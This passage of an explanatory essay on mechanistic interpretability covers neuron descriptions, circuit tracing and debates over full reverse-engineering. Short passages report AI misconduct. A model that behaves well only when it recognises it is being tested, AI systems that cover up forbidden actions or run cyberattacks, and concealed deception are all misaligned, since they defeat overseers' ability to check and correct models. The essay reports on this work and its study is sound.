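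Here x is the vector the neuron reads from the residual stream, and g and u are lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor largely determines the sign of h. The neuron multiplies h by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron that does one job when h is positive and an unrelated job when h is negative therefore counts as two poles with one job each. The share of whole neurons with a single job must be lower than 90 percent unless the exceptions are on the same neurons.

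The 90 percent figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting the weak activations gives it more jobs, though related ones. When Cammarata examined small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The figure depends too on what counts as one job, for example whether equivalent idioms in two languages do. Cammarata regards it as a rough indication and included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

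The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure progress on a single scale, because the models, tools and standards all changed. But the newer descriptions can be used to predict which texts will activate a neuron. In a test that DeepTech深科技 describes, AI agents worked from written descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, they composed new texts that should make it fire and others with similar meanings that should not. Among the descriptions that the team could evaluate, 76 percent of the texts meant to activate a neuron produced strong activity, compared with 11 percent of the others.

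### How many neurons does a model need?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, examines whether a model can do without its weak activations. The researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. The loss rose by 2.9 percent.

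If a neuron's strong activations account for most of its effect, a description can omit much of the confusing weaker activity. Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activity by the circuits it took part in. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they also wrote that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic". Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy contrast, and texts with similar meanings were a harder test. In another experiment, they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing the strong activity could repair.

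A 2.9 percent rise may be more serious than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as developers add computation, a point Bushnaq and Gao made about sparse autoencoders. The test also left untouched the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted that expert as well and found that the model had kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, compared with 7.8 percent of those in the chosen experts. It also ranked all the neurons together and found that the model needed 12 percent to stay within the same loss.

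The group extended the measurement to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model the same 2.9 percent increase in loss and measured how many neurons it needed per token. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the figures from inneratom-ai show that the number of neurons needed rose in every family.

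| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also doubts that the neurons' apparent selectivity comes entirely from the neurons themselves. A router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so an expert's neurons receive only a narrow range of text. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens as when the router did. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

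A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Their measure m was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They estimated how much each neuron affected m, kept the most important neurons active and set the others to their average values. They then computed

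faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference for the correct verb. About 200 neurons nearly achieved this, and setting those neurons to their averages removed most of the preference.

These circuits were about as small as circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured those features partly because they measured an MLP layer's output, where the contributions of its neurons are mixed together. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question that leads from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, and could change the model's answer by adjusting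 them.

The 200 neurons are enough to choose between two forms of a verb in sentences built from templates, and the 286,000 preserve nearly all of a bigger model's predictions, but neither count establishes what any neuron means.

### Describing a neuron and understanding a computation

A neuron's description also depends on whether researchers look at what makes it fire or at what it does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and an automated description based on them does not mention John.

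In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This answers part of the argument about 25 connections, since a later neuron usually receives one concept at a time. But a neuron that contributes unrelated concepts at different times would pass the same test, so the result does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning.

Neurons can be useful even when no one can fully explain the computation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

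Several researchers thought the public response to Cammarata's essay went too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but saw no significant change in the prospects for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be true, because a person can have a label for most neurons and still understand very little of what they compute together. Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an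 open question.

One reason for the gap is that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that even a perfect set of features would have to share those dimensions. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a large virtual weight between them, which makes it look as if one affects the other. Anthropic researchers found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens. Someone who knows what two features mean and reads the weight between them could therefore describe a computation that the model never performs.

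Turner and colleagues, writing two months before Cammarata's essay, still treated neurons as polysemantic, but their argument about weights does not depend on this. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, researchers may be able to describe most neurons individually and still be unable to read the connections between them directly from the weights.

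## Do explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole?

Even if researchers correctly labeled every neuron, they would still have to combine their explanations of the parts into an explanation of the whole network with a manageable amount of work. Critics have argued that this may take too many hours, that researchers may have shown only the circuits that are easy to understand, and that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to grasp.

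### Too many hours

"Zoom In" drew on thousands of hours of studying the neurons of one image model. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours (*Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*), Olah called scale the main downside of circuits. The largest circuit the team had understood in detail had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many.

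Olah was still optimistic. He thought large models might be easier to understand in some ways, and that recurring patterns, or "motifs", can shrink a problem tenfold or more. If the stakes were high enough, society might also pay many people to audit a network. And researchers could build on small circuits to study larger structures, much as biologists study tissues as well as cells. But even the 50-fold saving from the curve detectors' motif would have left a gap of tens of thousands. In 2023 Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* conceded that the team's longer-term path to scaling "has often been obscure", because the team had concentrated on foundations.

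Since then, AI models have taken over much of the work. They write and test descriptions of neurons, as in the 2026 neuron studies, and Cammarata wants to use them to run experiments on circuits "at agentic scale". Better tools have also made people faster. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported that a trained researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanisms behind a model's answer in under ten minutes. The overall picture was usually clear within an hour or two, but testing it could take longer.

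AI agents can now investigate a whole model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a vector from the residual stream in words, and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. They gave this tool to agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

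This greatly weakens the objection about hours for naming parts and finding particular faults, but it helps less with combining the parts into an explanation of the whole. A description of a vector covers what the model represents at one point, not the steps that produced it. Even if agents wrote a million correct explanations, someone would still need a way to turn them into an understanding of the model.

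### Only the easy circuits?

In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, which had sometimes produced only an illusion of progress. Research on single neurons was one of their two main examples. They wanted researchers to state clear hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Circuits research is open to this criticism because a circuit with a neat explanation is more likely to attract attention and be published than one nobody understands.

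Early readers of "Zoom In" had more specific worries. One imagined a network that had learned a finite state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of internal states as it reads its input. This mechanism could be very important but hard to unravel. Another thought that very deep networks with a residual stream seem to adjust their data gradually instead of taking steps a person would recognise. A third feared that researchers would explain 95 percent of a network's weights but miss something like deception in the other 5 percent. One reply suggested rebuilding the network from the part that people understand and measuring how much worse it performs.

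Researchers can examine these worries in Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its task is to reproduce the MLP layers' outputs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

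For each prompt, the researchers keep the attention patterns of the original model fixed and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is then a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight from s to t, summed over all the direct routes between them. All such effects on t, including those from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, add up to the input that determines whether t becomes active. The researchers draw the effects as arrows in an "attribution graph" that runs from the prompt to the next token.

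Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the less important parts, and the result typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so people group features with related meanings by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features that promote naming a capital, and together they raise the probability of "Austin". A shortcut operates alongside these two steps. To check the graph, the team suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, which then named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland,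 the model answered "Sacramento", which it could not have done by reciting a memorised sentence about Dallas.

The method can also prove researchers wrong, as Leavitt and Morcos had asked. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise rhyming verse, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The team had not preregistered its expectation, but it labeled the features before measuring the effects of interventions.

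These examples are also evidence against the idea that deep networks with a residual stream only adjust their data gradually, because on some prompts Claude 3.5 Haiku takes steps that people can name.

Selection remains a concern because Lindsey and colleagues published only successes. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed the features or because the model does not always plan. The estimate of a quarter is also rough and based on prompts the researchers chose, so it may not hold for the model's ordinary use.

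The graphs also leave out much of the computation. They take the attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model attended where it did, though Kamath and colleagues later began to explain this. Nobody can interpret the error terms. The substitute model may also reach the same output by a different route than the original, so interventions on the original are needed to check the graphs.

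Ameisen and colleagues ran something close to the test that the early reader had suggested. They took a small 18-layer model, replaced its MLP layers with the transcoder and left out the error terms. This substitute and the original had the same most likely next token on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts, which excluded cases where the original was very confident or wrong. But the test was made easier by keeping the original attention layers and using all the transcoder's features, including any that people could not interpret.

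The worry about state machines is harder to test this way. Each graph explains one token, so it could show one step of such a machine but not how the whole machine works. As for the hidden 5 percent, Lindsey and colleagues warned of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss computation that mattered for safety.

### Is there a short enough description?

Lindsey and colleagues called the model's "massive complexity" their most consistent finding. They wrote that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could apparently describe its mechanisms faithfully. If the graph has to be that large because of the model itself rather than the tools, more hours of analysis will not produce an explanation that a person can grasp.

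In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, the network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights. They concluded that people can understand such a network far more easily through the code that makes it than through its trained weights. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and suggested that neuroscientists pay more attention to learning and development.

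Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the behaviour of a complex system, such as the weather or a brain, emerges from a vast number of interactions, and that studying the parts one by one does not reveal it. They also doubted that anyone could compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation a person could hold in mind. They preferred to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the network that correspond to a behaviour or concept.

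Emergence does not by itself show that the reductionist bet will fail. Even in Conway's Game of Life, large grids often contain recurring patterns, and an algorithm called Hashlife can save an enormous amount of computation by storing and reusing its results for them. SHA-256, a function computers use to produce a fingerprint of a file, was designed to have no shortcut of this kind, and none is known. Training on an orderly world should give a network some reusable structure, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

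The argument from compression is stronger, because a language model stores many facts. No general rule implies that Austin is the capital of Texas, so a complete description of the model has to include that fact. The method the model uses to look up and combine such facts might still be simple, as it was in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model. Knowing the method counts as success if explaining "a whole network" means explaining its methods, but not if it means explaining everything the network contains.

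Some researchers are following Lillicrap and Kording's suggestion to look for laws of training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this "learning mechanics". It is mostly meant to predict broad quantities, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows, and leaves out most of the detail in any single model. Simon and colleagues see it as a partner to the study of circuits, as physics is to biology. They accept that such a theory would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. For example, a law that predicts a model's error would not explain how the model chose "Austin".

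The theory of training could, however, help test what circuits researchers assume. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions: that features correspond to directions, that features and circuits occupy particular parts of a network, that each matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler modules. The last is close to the claim that explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole. A successful theory might show when that assumption holds.

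### Networks built to be understood

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the attempt to understand networks fully. Gao compared other methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer had not noticed. Knowing why a safety method works also makes it easier to tell whether it will work on a very different future model.

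Gao argued that researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. They can replace a feature's activity with values simulated from its explanation, or use causal scrubbing to test a proposed circuit, and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available. Gao concluded that the field should start with weaker measures and work up to stricter ones, and should give more credit for rigour.

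The main evidence of progress came from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained "weight-sparse" transformers. These are small language models in which training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao and colleagues compared their circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit for how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. The GPT-2 circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and did not cover the MLP layers. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. A person could often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

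The circuits also passed a somewhat harder test. Researchers usually switch off everything outside a circuit by setting it to its average value on examples of the task, which can leak information about the task into the result. The OpenAI team used averages over all the training text instead.

Training sparse models is the best reply to the argument from compression, because it changes the network being explained. Even if an ordinary network has no short description, developers could train one that does. But the sparse models are new, and explaining them does not explain any model already in use. Gao acknowledged that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits, so the doubt about selection applies here too. Gao also accepted that the method cannot scale to the most advanced models. The hope is that fully understanding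 a model on the scale of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, would reveal motifs that make GPT-2 easier to understand, and so on for larger models. This extends Olah's answer of 2021, but as of late 2025 nobody had fully understood a model on the scale of GPT-1.

A commenter on Gao's post thought the goal itself was unattainable. Nobody can hold all of a model's detail in mind. A person with enough time to study any particular question about the model would still need all that detail to be certain of the answer, because hidden structure anywhere in the model could overturn it. The commenter thought that even answers that are probably right were hard to get in practice, partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that researchers switch off. An effort that settles for probable answers also no longer differs much from the less ambitious work Gao was arguing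 against.

This argument convincingly shows that we can't be certain, but engineers and biologists rarely are either. A rigorous account of most of a model's computation would be enough to win the bet as Olah and colleagues first described it, even if some doubt remained about the rest.

Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find an explanation for every small region of a model's data and still have none that covers all of it. Attribution graphs raise this problem because each one describes the model's computation on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to go further by interpreting the transcoder's weights, which apply to every prompt, but interference often made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs. The approach worked for the addition of small numbers, which shows that explanations can extend beyond single prompts in at least one orderly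 domain.

### What the research teams chose

Two of the leading teams have since moved away from full reverse-engineering. One is the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team would work on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and judge methods by their performance on concrete tasks.

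Part of their reason was that progress towards full reverse-engineering, including their own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors, with no sign that these would go away, and self-repair made experiments hard to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier. Models also now write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, which makes their algorithms more complicated. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was improving sparse autoencoders by measures whose value was unclear, and learned more when it began to ask what the technique could do.

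Nanda and colleagues also thought that useful work requires much less than full understanding. Their main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared never to misbehave in Anthropic's existing alignment tests but had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

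Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading it. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

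In the discussion of the DeepMind post, a long-standing sceptic of the field called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". Another commenter complained that everyone seemed to have given up, and argued that important discoveries often come from curiosity, without a plan for how they will be useful.

A change of priorities is weak evidence against the bet, because a team can reasonably drop a project that would succeed too late. Nanda and colleagues wanted results within about ten years and gave particular weight to the chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive in two to five years. They said they could not rule out success for more ambitious work, given time and investment. Lindsey's two reasons, given above, concern urgent uses for the team's skills and are not findings that decomposition fails. Olah had also planned for partial success. In the 80,000 Hours interview, his fallback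 goals were to understand one slice of a model, such as whether it was being manipulative, or simply to catch some of its problems.

The decisions are some evidence, since these teams had invested heavily in the program and knew its difficulties well. But the technical obstacles that Nanda and colleagues listed are better evidence, and other researchers can check them. Within a year, Cammarata was arguing that one of those obstacles, superposition, had never been the main problem.
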